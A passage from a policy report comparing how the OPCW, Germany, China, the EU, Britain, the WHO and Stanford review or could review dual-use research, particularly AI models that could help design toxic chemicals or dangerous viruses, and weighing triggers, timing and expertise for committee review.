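Professional codes offer some guidance on matters the treaty leaves to chemists' own judgment. In 2015, experts from 24 countries drew up the OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines*. According to the OPCW's 2025 leaflet, their core principle is that achievements in chemistry should benefit humankind and protect the environment. Under the guidelines, teachers, chemists and policymakers should also be aware that people can use chemicals as weapons.

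The experts meant the Hague Ethical Guidelines to be used in writing other codes, and they accepted that a code could support the goals of the Chemical Weapons Convention without mentioning chemical weapons. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, endorsed the guidelines for this use and as points for discussion. In 2016, 30 scientists from 18 countries used them to write a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, the first international code based on the guidelines (OPCW, 2016).

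A code can influence only people who have heard of it and want to follow it. The drug-discovery company's scientists did not think about misuse until 2021, six years after the guidelines appeared. They were the kind of well-meaning specialists a code ought to reach, though one company's experience does not show that codes fail in general.

In their 2022 paper, the same scientists nevertheless took the Hague guidelines as a model. They wanted companies that use AI to find drugs to agree on a code of conduct, train their employees, secure their technology and control who can use it. They also had several more specific suggestions:

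- Developers could let outsiders use a model through an online interface without giving them a copy, and release code and data only on request.
- Companies could have a hotline for telling the authorities about anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine.
- Universities could extend ethics training to computing students, who may never take a chemistry course.
- Conferences could bring together scientists and policymakers to discuss the risks.

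The team also drew attention to a debate over broader impact statements, which describe how research might affect society. Researchers might have to submit these statements to conferences, funders and institutional review boards. The paper came no closer than this to proposing institutional review, and it did not suggest a committee for chemistry.

Restricting access is the most useful of these ideas against misuse, because it can stop an outsider who ignores codes of conduct. But it works only for models that are hard to replace. The company's scientists acknowledged that their own generator resembled open-source software that was already easy to obtain.

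### The treaty organisation's work on AI

The OPCW has been studying AI more closely since 2024, when it held a conference on the subject in Morocco with 190 participants. It then appointed 15 experts, who worked through 2025 and published their findings in March as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They found that software for planning chemical syntheses can now do some of the work that used to require long experience. Some suppliers offer such tools with little or no check on who uses them.

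None of the group's 16 recommendations calls for a committee to review research. Half concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as processing countries' declarations or training inspectors. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

The group's recommendations that bear most directly on misuse are about suppliers and users. It wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and to warn those companies about the risks. It also wants national authorities to have a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries or work on new toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. It discusses safeguards for suppliers, including checks on customers' identity and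 purpose, filters that block designs for prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous abilities before a model is released.

These measures could catch an outsider who signs up for a commercial service but would do little about someone who runs open-source software on a private computer, where no supplier sees the queries.

Another recommendation shows why advance review might still be useful. The group suggests that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents and look for ways of making such agents without controlled ingredients, so that it can find gaps in the schedules before an attacker does. This is a sensible defensive project, but the finished map would help an attacker if it leaked. Before the work begins, someone independent should therefore help decide who may see the results, and dual-use committees exist to make this kind of decision.

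Changes to the treaty's procedures will probably take longer. In October 2026, Britain called for members to update the verification system to account for new technology, partly through a review conference in 2028, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. At the members' annual conference the next month, Britain warned that AI could change both the nature and the prevalence of the chemical threat.

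### Does chemistry need its own committee?

Chemical attacks are more local than pandemics. In August 2013 Syria's government fired at least ten rockets filled with poison gas at the suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Unlike a virus, the gas could not spread from person to person around the world.

The difference matters to a committee that weighs expected deaths. The computational study imagined earlier had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and an expected toll of one death. A chemistry study that might contribute to an attack on the scale of the one in 2013 would have the same expected toll if its chance of doing so were about 1 in 1,400, roughly 700 times as high.

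A supporter of chemical review could reply that the probabilities may well differ that much, since chemical attacks keep happening and nobody has yet caused a pandemic with an engineered virus. This is a fair point about chemical weapons in general, but it is weak evidence about AI research. The attackers in Syria and Britain worked for governments and used agents that chemists had known for decades, so a university committee could not have prevented the attacks by reviewing a computer model.

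Controls on precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals, have a better chance than institutional review of stopping an attacker. They apply to anyone who needs the materials, including people who would never submit a project to a committee. They work especially well for chemicals because a large attack needs a large quantity of material.

AI could weaken these controls in two ways. Planning software might find a way to make an agent from ingredients that no government monitors. A customer might also order the work from a remotely operated laboratory without buying or handling the ingredients, and the OPCW group warns that monitoring purchases may then give only a partial picture. But somebody still has to supply the materials and run the machines. Governments can respond without a research committee by updating their lists and making laboratory operators check their customers and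 orders.

The case for a separate chemistry committee at every university is therefore weak. Defining what the committee should review would also be hard, because drug designers routinely predict toxicity to avoid it, and a broad rule would cover a large share of medical chemistry.

A better option is to let committees that already review dual-use biology also consider a few chemical projects. These might include deliberate searches for new warfare agents, or models built specifically to predict how lethal a chemical would be to people. The committees would need toxicologists and synthetic chemists, whom current rules do not require an IRE to include. Precursor controls do not address who should receive such a project's model and results, but a committee could decide that before the researchers release anything.

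## How do other countries review research that could endanger the public?

Germany already has committees that could review AI models that design poisons or viruses. They review projects because somebody might misuse the results, whether the work involves human subjects, living organisms or only a computer. Chinese committees have a similarly wide remit and can also forbid a project. The European Union and Britain mostly rely on questions that funders ask applicants, and the World Health Organization (WHO) offers voluntary guidance.

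### Germany's advisory committees

The German system grew out of the same bird flu experiments that led to the first American dual-use policy. In an interview with Dreyer (2026), *Militärforschung*, Britta Siegmund, a physician who co-chairs the national committee on such research, recalls that Germans argued for a long time about whether to regulate it by law. Scientists said they should regulate themselves, and they got their way. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, set up a Joint Committee to promote self-regulation.

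The Joint Committee normally leaves individual projects to local committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs, from the German abbreviation). Its fifth activity report, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), reports at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. Some universities share one, including 15 in Bavaria. About a third of the institutions have a single commissioner instead of a committee. These figures date from September 2024, and the Joint Committee has since produced a newer report, announced in the DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026). The Joint Committee's mandate now runs until 2030, according to the Leopoldina.

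Research is "security-relevant" if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm life, health, freedom, property, the environment or certain other interests. It becomes "of concern" if the misuse could be direct and the damage significant. Siegmund remarked that anyone with a lively imagination can find a security problem in any project, but that little research meets the stricter definition.

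A model that designs viruses could meet the German definition but not the one in the July 2026 American policy. Under the German definition, a committee still has to decide how direct the misuse would be, as under the older American rules.

Germany's research ethics committees (KEFs) have a limited legal basis. The higher education laws of eight German states call on universities to handle security-relevant research responsibly, and four of those laws explicitly require the committees to be involved. The DFG, a research funder, asks applicants to check their own projects. If they see a direct risk of serious misuse, they must explain how the benefits compare with the risks and how they would reduce those risks. They must also attach a KEF's opinion if their university's rules require them to consult one. In some international programmes, the federal research ministry requires applicants to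 consult their institution's KEF, if it has one, before they apply.

The KEF's opinion is advisory, and the lead researcher remains responsible for the decision. But a university deciding whether to support a project can also ask a KEF for advice, so an unfavourable opinion may stop the work in practice. Binding rules come mainly from laws on laboratory safety and exports. The laboratory laws apply to companies too, but they cover physical organisms.

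### What the German committees have decided

Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that KEFs considered at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and advised outright against nine of them, about 7%. The true number of cases is probably much higher, because only 72 of 142 contact persons replied to the latest survey, which covered 2022 and 2023. Their institutions had 59 of the 122 committees.

That survey recorded at least 30 projects. The committees cleared at least seven without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two entirely. They took between a week and three months to handle an enquiry.

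The committees recommended conditions short of a ban. One was that researchers working with potentially pandemic pathogens should bring any risky results back to the committee before publishing them. In other cases, a KEF recommended limits on publication or a higher level of laboratory safety than the state authority had required. Committees also advised against creating pathogen variants that nobody had described before. A committee could similarly advise an AI developer to return for a second review if a model proved better than expected at designing viruses that infect humans.

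Of the two projects refused outright, one looked to the committee like an arms collaboration, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military. Neither refusal was about a pathogen. KEFs spend much of their time on foreign partners, military funding and export rules. The presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina warned in their preface to the report against overloading the KEFs with new tasks. A committee for AI research in biology could also drift toward reviewing foreign partners and funding, since these are easier to check than the future uses of a model.

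Only two of the 30 projects were recorded as computer science, although 15 had no field recorded. None of the projects that Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe from those two years was a biological design tool or a molecule generator. The closest was simulation software for studying fluids and semiconductors, and the committee objected to the partner companies' military ties.

However, some members of Germany's Joint Committee have rehearsed an AI review by holding a mock consultation on the 2022 study in which a drug-design model generated toxic molecules. They used the committee's own list of questions, which includes several that American IRBs are mostly told to leave out: whether the dangerous results are new or could also come from published work, how much damage misuse could do, whether countermeasures exist, and what harm might follow from *not* doing the research.

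The exercise was a sensible test of the questions, but an easy one for the reviewers, because the study was designed to explore misuse and the published paper already described the danger. The company's original drug-design model would have been a harder test.

German researchers often don't know where to ask for advice. On average, the contact persons estimated their own committee's visibility at less than 50%, and a quarter estimated it at below 30%. Only 14 of the 72 said they knew of teaching at their institution that covered the ethics of security-relevant research.

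### When an ordinary ethics committee takes on misuse

Some ethics committees in Germany have taken on wider duties like those proposed for IRBs. At more than a third of the institutions, the ethics committee that reviews security-relevant research also handles general research ethics, or research on people and animals. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found that where medical and psychological ethics committees had taken on this work, their application forms still dealt mainly with the welfare of test subjects.

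A new remit may change little if the committee keeps its old forms and habits, but universities can fix this. The ethics committee for informatics at the University of Hamburg asks applicants about misuse and military use as well as about test subjects and data protection, so applicants whose projects have no human subjects still have a relevant question to answer. The University of Mannheim's ethics committee calls in two extra members with suitable expertise when a case raises security concerns. An IRB could copy both measures at little expense, although American regulations would not let the outside experts vote unless they joined the board.

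Machine learning expertise is scarcer. In October 2024, the Joint Committee's members included a specialist in machine learning theory, a virologist and a chemist, but a local KEF may have no machine learning specialist. If a case is too difficult for a KEF, the Leopoldina can appoint a temporary group of specialists to assess its risks and benefits. AI projects in biology seem well suited to this kind of review.

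In June 2026 the research committee of the German Bundestag published a technology assessment, *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz*. It covers the security risks of research in biotechnology and AI, and the spread of biological weapons.

### China's binding review

China's regulations impose a much stronger duty. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which took effect on 1 December that year. The measures require review of research on people and laboratory animals, as most countries do, and also of work that involves neither but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

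That last category covers the gap in the American rules. A model that could help design a human virus poses a possible risk to life and health, so on a natural reading its developers would need approval before starting. But the Measures do not mention pathogens or weapons, and a committee that thinks of ethics mainly as fairness and privacy might not read them that way.

The duty applies to companies as well as universities, research institutes and hospitals. An organisation must set up its own committee if it works in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research touches on ethically "sensitive" areas, a term the Measures do not define. An organisation without a suitable committee must ask another organisation's committee to do the review.

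A committee has at least seven members. They must include scientific peers, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from other organisations. At least five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision, whereas an IRB needs only a simple majority. The committee can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it, usually within 30 days, and it can later suspend or end the work. A researcher can appeal a decision, but only to the same committee.

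Anyone who proceeds without approval faces penalties and may be liable in civil or criminal law if the work causes damage or amounts to a crime. The German system has no equivalent for a researcher who ignores a KEF.

Researchers must explain in their application how they will announce their results, which is especially useful for AI projects because it gives the committee a chance to discuss publication before anything is public. The criteria for judging projects are less well suited to preventing misuse. Committees must check that algorithms and models are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and that the data are secure. These criteria suit a system that makes decisions about its users, but they do not cover what a stranger could do with the system. If a committee reviewing a virus-design model took transparency to mean full publication, it would increase the danger. The only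 criterion that clearly covers misuse is the general one that risks must be reasonable in relation to benefits.

A study with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe could also qualify for the fast track, which lets two members review a project if its ethical risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up. The American standard of minimal risk is almost the same and has the same weakness. A careful committee would also consider the size of the possible disaster, since the rule refers to both the likelihood and the degree of risk. If either reviewer has doubts, the project must go to a full meeting.

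### The second review for listed research

Some Chinese projects need approval from outside experts as well. The ministry keeps a list of seven activities, and a project on the list goes to a second panel after the local committee has passed it. The first five are:

- synthesising new species that could significantly affect human life and health, the environment or people's values;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and growing them into animals;
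- altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos;
- testing brain implants on patients with neurological or mental illness;
- building systems that join people and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health.

The other two are mainly about AI. One covers models and applications that can mobilise public opinion, and reviewing these could protect citizens from manipulation or the government from criticism. The other covers highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are safety or health risks.

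A provincial authority or the responsible national ministry convenes the second panel, which has at least five leading scientists in the field as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that reviewed the project cannot sit on the panel. Two-thirds of the panel must agree, and the local committee then bases its decision on the panel's opinion. Once listed work begins, the local committee must check it at least every six months, compared with every twelve months for other projects.

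The list fits AI research in biology poorly. Building a new human virus from an AI design could count as synthesising a new species, although it is debatable whether a virus is a species in the intended sense. An automated laboratory that handles pathogens might count as a highly autonomous system. A model that only produces the virus's sequence fits neither description, so it would get only a local review. As in the United States, the most thorough scrutiny would begin only when somebody built the virus.

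China could correct this more easily than most countries, because the Measures let the ministry change the list as needs arise. The ministry could add an entry for models designed to enhance dangerous pathogens without writing a new regulation.

### China's AI rules of 2026

In April 2026 the industry ministry and other departments issued separate trial rules on AI ethics. The procedure seems to follow the earlier Measures closely. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* reports that the draft had the same follow-up intervals (at most twelve months for ordinary projects and six for those that need outside experts) and the same 72-hour limit for emergency reviews. The draft also provided for external centres that offer ethics review as a service, which could help small companies without their own committee.

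China's AI rules are harder for a company to ignore. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, companies must show proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the authorities. A company therefore needs a committee's approval before it can bring a product to market, and the authorities would notice at filing if it had skipped the review.

The hazards singled out for outside review are less relevant to population risk. Geopolitechs names AI that can mobilise public opinion, make highly autonomous decisions or integrate closely with people. All three were already on the 2023 list, and none describes a biological design tool.

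Outsiders cannot easily judge how the Chinese system works in practice. Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and report on the committees' work by the end of March each year, but the Measures do not require the ministry to publish the reports. The German surveys are incomplete, but they show the public how many projects German committees considered, how many they advised against and some of the reasons.

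### European grants

The European Union ties its review to research funding. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, must assess their own projects, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert note that this assessment covers risks to people, animals and the environment from misuse of the research. The guidelines also recommend that projects set up advisory bodies for such questions. In a separate question, applicants state whether their project will develop or use AI and, if so, whether this raises concerns about human rights and values.

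Ethics experts working for the European Commission then examine proposals that raise serious issues. They can attach requirements to a grant, and the Commission can reject a proposal on ethical grounds. Researchers who take the money must meet these requirements, whether they are building a computer model or running a laboratory experiment.

The weak point is the first step, because a team that sees no danger in its genome model will answer no to the question on misuse, and may discuss only bias or privacy in its answer about AI. The form would work better for this purpose if it combined the two questions and asked whether someone could use the AI system itself to design something harmful.

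The EU does not require such review for research outside the programme. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, exempts models developed solely for research. The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would impose biosecurity duties, mainly on companies that supply synthetic DNA and the machines for making it. It would not create a committee to review research projects.

Export law can apply to information as well as goods. EU rules require a licence to send certain dual-use goods abroad, and they also cover software, technology sent by email and some kinds of technical assistance. In 2012 the Dutch government used export law to make the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain a licence before he published his bird flu results in an American journal. He got the licence and the paper was published. A European government can therefore treat a scientific paper as an export, but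 the Dutch government did so only after the experiments were finished, too late to influence how he carried them out.

### Britain's funders and its new laboratory

British funders have asked about misuse since 2005, when the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust adopted a joint policy. Applicants have to consider whether others could misuse their work, and the funders ask reviewers to look for the same risk. In principle, this covers computational biology, because the question is about the outcome of the research. The funders can withhold their money, but they have no power over work that others fund.

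The National AI Biosecurity Initiative of 2026 does not change this. Its main element is a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine and treatment development. The St Kitts Nevis Observer, which carried the government's description of the lab, reports £100 million in public funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as computing credits and access to their models. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will also take part.

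The initiative improves Britain's ability to respond to a biological attack or a natural epidemic, but it does not include a procedure for reviewing other people's projects. The laboratory may also need review itself, because it will bring together biologists and some of the most capable AI models to study dangerous pathogens, and some of its results could help an attacker. The government plans a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities, and says it will give details later. That committee could review the laboratory's projects for the risk of misuse before they start, if the government gives it that task.

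### The WHO's guidance

In 2022 the WHO published a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It brings together laboratory safety, laboratory security and the oversight of dual-use research, and is addressed to governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and scientists. According to the framework, the risks are changing as biology converges with other fields, including AI.

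The framework can help a country without a review system that wants to build one, but it cannot require any country to do so, and researchers don't have to submit projects to the WHO. Chan and colleagues note that international committees seeking to set guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology have struggled with inadequate funding, weak enforcement and the speed of progress in AI.

The lack of a common rule matters more for computer models than for laboratory work, because a model that one country refuses to approve can be trained in another and downloaded anywhere. China partly addresses this for joint projects by requiring its researchers to pass any ethics review required by their foreign partners' countries, as well as China's own. But American rules would usually not require a review for a genome model built with an American team.

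### Advice or approval?

| | What brings a project under review | Who judges it | Force of the verdict | Work done only on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Possible misuse of the results, in any field | A local committee or commissioner | Advice, which universities and funders may act on | Covered |
| China | Research on people or animals, or other ethical risks, such as those to health or public order | A local committee, plus outside experts for listed work | Binding | Covered, but usually without the second review |
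| EU grants | An application to Horizon Europe | The applicant, then the Commission's ethics experts | Binding on grant holders | Covered if the EU pays |
| UK funders | An application to a funder with a misuse policy | The applicant, then the funder's assessors | The funder can refuse the money | Covered in principle |

Binding review is the obvious choice for anyone worried about a reckless researcher. A KEF can advise against releasing a model, but the developer can release it anyway. Under the Chinese rules, releasing it without approval would be illegal.

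But a binding verdict affects only the projects that reach a committee. Suppose that researchers begin ten dangerous projects in a year, bring five of them to a committee, and follow its advice on four. Making the advice compulsory would change the outcome for only one project. Better publicity or a compulsory question on every grant application might bring in several of the five that the committee never saw. The low visibility of the German committees suggests that unseen projects are a real problem there.

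Mandatory review can also discourage honesty. Siegmund describes the KEFs as protecting scientists, who can bring them projects they are worried about. But a researcher who might lose a project by submitting it for review has a reason to describe it as harmless. China counters this by penalizing the falsification of documents, which may deter deliberate lies but is less effective against researchers who have convinced themselves that they have nothing to report.

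The case for giving ethics committees binding power is strongest at release, the one step nobody can reverse. A German university could keep its KEF advisory on most questions but require the committee's approval before anyone publishes a model that the KEF has classed as "of concern". This would affect few projects if the strict definition covers as little research as Siegmund says.

### One national panel or many local ones?

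Germany's figures are a good reason for some centralisation. Eleven committees handled the 30 projects recorded in 2022 and 2023, an average of fewer than two each per year. The other 48 committees at the institutions that replied apparently had no cases. Committees that meet so rarely have little chance to learn from experience, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert say institutions often lack ways to keep the expertise they gain.

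A single national panel could easily have heard all 124 cases recorded in eight years, which is about 16 a year. If the true number were five times higher, the panel would still have had fewer than two a week. Jordan doubted that one body could cope with the projects that might need review, and she was probably right about a committee covering every social effect of AI. Her objection is much weaker for a panel that sees only projects that could lead directly to serious harm.

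Local committees can talk to researchers before a plan is fixed, and they are more likely to hear about unreported projects. But they are also closer to the university's interests, and members may be reluctant to obstruct a colleague's large grant. China's second panel deals with this by excluding members of any committee that has already approved the work.

Combining local and national review, as China does, makes sense for AI research in biology, provided that the right projects reach the national level. China refers projects by topic, but its topics don't include pathogen-design models. Germany lets a KEF ask for specialist help with cases it can't assess itself, which can work for a hazard that nobody has listed, but only if the members realise they need help. Requiring a short list of model types to go to national experts, and letting local committees refer anything else, would cover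 both listed and unlisted hazards.

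## How would a committee review an AI project?

A review committee must decide which projects to review and when, what to ask, and what to do if the answers are unsatisfactory. Jordan's 2019 proposal and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review set out the most complete procedures for AI research. A few laboratories and funders have begun writing their own.

### Risk groups borrowed from biosafety

Biosafety committees sort microbes into four risk groups and review work with the more dangerous ones more closely. Jordan proposes four similar groups for AI, based on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could prevent it and whether a remedy exists. Software that adjusts a game to the player's skill belongs in group 1 because it threatens nobody. Group 2 covers limited harm that people can correct in time, such as a diagnostic program that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it.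 In group 3, the harm is significant, and developers should build countermeasures alongside the system. In group 4, the harm is irreparable and countermeasures are far off.

The group largely determines the level of review. Classroom demonstrations on isolated computers are exempt. A team with a group 1 project only has to notify the committee, while most group 2 projects need approval before they start. The most worrying projects in groups 3 and 4 go to a federal committee as well as the local one, and Jordan would prefer the federal committee to handle dual-use research too. Applicants describe the expected risks and benefits, their cybersecurity, any conflicts of interest and how they will share the results.

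Those questions would suit a genome model, but the risk groups would not. Jordan defines the groups mainly by how a system affects people's welfare and their ability to make decisions. The danger of a genome model depends on who can access it, so the same model might belong in group 2 on a locked server and in group 4 on a public website. A committee would have to classify the release plan together with the model.

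### Review as a condition of a grant

Stanford's panel gets its influence from a grant programme, which first judges proposals on scientific merit and then sends the panel only those it wants to fund. Bernstein and colleagues describe how the panel reviews them.

Each team has already written a statement, often about a page long, on the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It must also say what the team will do about those risks. The designers added that requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. At least two panel members, one from the broad field and one with a different perspective, read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some teams to respond. It then makes a recommendation, but the funder makes the final decision.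 According to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review*, the exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and it eventually supported every proposal. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval, 37% to 77%). All were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required.

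These opinions come from people who had just won grants. Bernstein and colleagues also say that they did not know the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that some had applied because of the review. Their interviews with 16 grant holders are more informative. Four could name a concrete change they had made, and one was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. On 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel also raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned, which is good evidence that outsiders notice risks a team misses.

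The panel was less good at recommending what to do about the risks, and it suggested specific ways to reduce them for only six projects. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

In one case, a team wanted to build models that interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability research. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states could already build their own. The panel answered that acknowledging a danger does not prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious users would find other data more attractive. It then approved the project without asking the team to respond. If a committee treated a virus model this way, it would identify the problem without solving it.

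Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. The reviews identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects. The panel defines misuse broadly, including surveillance, so a committee worried about mass casualties would be concerned about far fewer of these projects.

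### A toxicity model and the framework it prompted

One Stanford project, which aimed to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, closely resembled the chemical case that began with a drug-design model. Examples on the panel's form helped the researchers see that someone could use their tool to find poisons, so they promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more because the tool would attract malicious users. According to Stanford HAI, the team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help.

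The panel had no ready answer either. David Magnus, one of its chairs, recalls in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers wanted to prevent misuse but "had no idea of what to do". He, Artem Trotsyuk and others therefore wrote a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2024. It covers three examples: drug-discovery tools that someone could use to make poisons or bioweapons, artificial patient data that produces misleading results, and health sensors that could also be used to spy on patients.

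Trotsyuk and his colleagues recommend that researchers build safeguards into their models, such as restricted access, audits of the training data, and enough transparency for others to understand how a model works. They also recommend that researchers keep consulting other people as the work proceeds. Their framework also includes ways to stop a project, or a particular user, when the risks outweigh the benefits.

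A committee could use the framework as a list of options. For a virus model, restricting access would provide most of the protection, because the data audits are meant to find bias, and publishing full details of a dangerous model could help someone copy it. The framework's instruction to stop when risks outweigh benefits is the hardest to follow, because a committee must first find a way to compare them.

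### What laboratories and funders already do

At a National Academies workshop in April 2025, Jim Brase of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said the laboratory was extending its dual-use reviews to computational research. Livermore is well placed to do this because most of its projects combine computing with experiments. But the National Academies report that Brase said it lacked the tools and policies to make consistent, defensible decisions about releasing data and models. If a national laboratory with experienced reviewers finds this difficult, an ordinary university probably will as well.

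The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that builds, funds and hosts biological models, had trouble finding guidance. Girish Patangay told the same workshop that the organisation had worked with outside experts to create one risk framework for all biological foundation models, large general-purpose models that other researchers can adapt. A shared framework saves each team from writing its own, but an organisation that applies one to its own models is still reviewing its own work.

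CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, requires award holders to assess the biosecurity risks of their work, according to its *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*. The assessment must cover whether the work could generate viruses with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential. CEPI also plans several layers of protection for an AI system of its own, possibly including an AI agent that watches for new risks.

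### What should bring a project under review?

A committee could select projects by their training data, intended use, computing power or capability, meaning what the finished model can do.

| Trigger | When a committee can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before training | Someone can add dangerous data later |
| Intended use | Before funding | A harmless purpose can produce a dangerous tool |
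| Computing power | Before training | A small, specialised model can still be dangerous |
| Capability | After training | The model already exists, and testing needs agreed methods |

The first three triggers would probably all have missed the drug-design model that generated toxic molecules, because the company built it to find medicines, trained it without known chemical warfare agents and ran it on its own server. Only a test of what the model could do would have revealed the danger.

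Testing every new model would be expensive, so committees also need something they can check earlier. For genome models, the best choice is the training data. The team already knows the answer to a factual question before it starts: whether the dataset includes viruses that infect humans.

Factual questions also work better than asking researchers what might go wrong. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British trial in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a list of risks with their grant applications. Most listed relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Several Stanford researchers asked for more specific prompts. The Institute for Progress's *Mitigating Risks from Dual Use Research* recommends an online questionnaire for biosafety committees, modelled on the Dutch government's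 Dual-Use Quickscan.

Keyword searches are a poor way to identify dangerous research. Signature Science's *Discerning Dangerous Gain of Function* describes a search that found about 20,100 papers mentioning "gain of function". After software and people sorted them, 145 appeared dangerous. A blog post on the same research, *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), counts only 15 that meet the federal criteria. Both figures are below 1% of the papers, but the first is nearly ten times the second, so a committee's workload would depend heavily on the definition it used. According to the post, most dangerous research is not called gain of function.

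Software can help with the first sorting. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 biology preprints for dual-use content. But people would still have to check the results. If 0.5% of those preprints were dangerous, and the software correctly classified 95% of both dangerous and harmless ones, it would flag about 2,800, of which only about 250 would be dangerous.

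### Fixed criteria or judgement?

Two committees may read the same rule differently. MITRE's *Potential Changes to Policies for Oversight DURC P3CO* (2023), a response by an American non-profit to proposed changes in federal policy, warned that replacing lists of pathogens with broader definitions could lead to "dramatically different interpretations of risk and uneven enforcement".

In September 2026, RAND proposed defined criteria for DGOF research, for use by both human experts and AI systems. These criteria would reduce this problem. Researchers could more easily predict whether a project would need review, and a national panel could see which criterion two committees had disagreed on. An AI reviewer could also do an initial screening of more applications than any panel has time to read.

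RAND based its criteria on the federal definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which requires a biological agent. For a model that only produces sequences, a committee would need equivalent criteria about what the model enables its users to do. An AI system that applied criteria consistently would still repeat the same mistake on every application if a criterion were bad. A committee should avoid sending a hazardous plan to an outside AI service, since that would disclose the plan to another organisation.

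### Before funding, training or release

Stanford holds its review before the funder releases the grant because researchers are most willing to change a plan when they are waiting for money. One grant holder there said the review still came too late to change anything, because the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. Reviewing only the proposals a funder wants to support also saves work. The European Union's previous research programme also did this, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

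Before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. Its abilities are clearer when the team is ready to publish, but by then the researchers have finished the work and want credit for it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told a National Academies workshop that publication was "way too late" to try to stop dangerous research. He also worried that researchers would try other journals until one accepted the paper.

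The best solution is to review high-risk projects twice, once before training and again before release. The committee can change the training data at the first review and act on test results at the second. An international group of biological model developers has already promised to test for dangerous abilities before release. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) welcomes this as a first step but argues that voluntary agreements are not enough. A committee could make the tests a condition of approval.

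A second review would delay some useful models, so most projects should need one only if the model is more capable than expected.

### Expertise and secrecy

A committee reviewing a genome model needs someone who understands viruses, someone who can test AI models and someone who knows how attackers might use them. MITRE notes that at some institutions a single person oversees all research and can't be an expert in everything. Stanford HAI suggests that the National Science Foundation recruit extra reviewers for particular projects, and thinks adding one or two people to an existing panel may take less time than setting up a new one.

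In a small field, however, the best-qualified reviewers may be the applicant's collaborators or competitors. Patangay also pointed out that researchers who build a model can analyse its risks better than a funder can. A committee will therefore depend on the applicants for much of its information, which is a good reason to have somebody else run the important tests.

Jordan wants a public register of AI projects, like the registers of clinical trials, and points out that drug companies already protect their trade secrets in those. For a dangerous model, the register would also have to protect the public, because an attacker could learn which model to steal from an entry that explained exactly why the committee was worried. The committee could publish the project's title, its decision and a general description of the safeguards, and keep the rest confidential. An independent auditor should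 be able to read the confidential file, because otherwise nobody outside the committee could tell whether it had done its job.

Reviewers may need some anonymity too. At Stanford, researchers receive the first comments without the reviewers' names, to protect relations between colleagues. The panel's chairs then handle the correspondence.

### Appeals and vetoes

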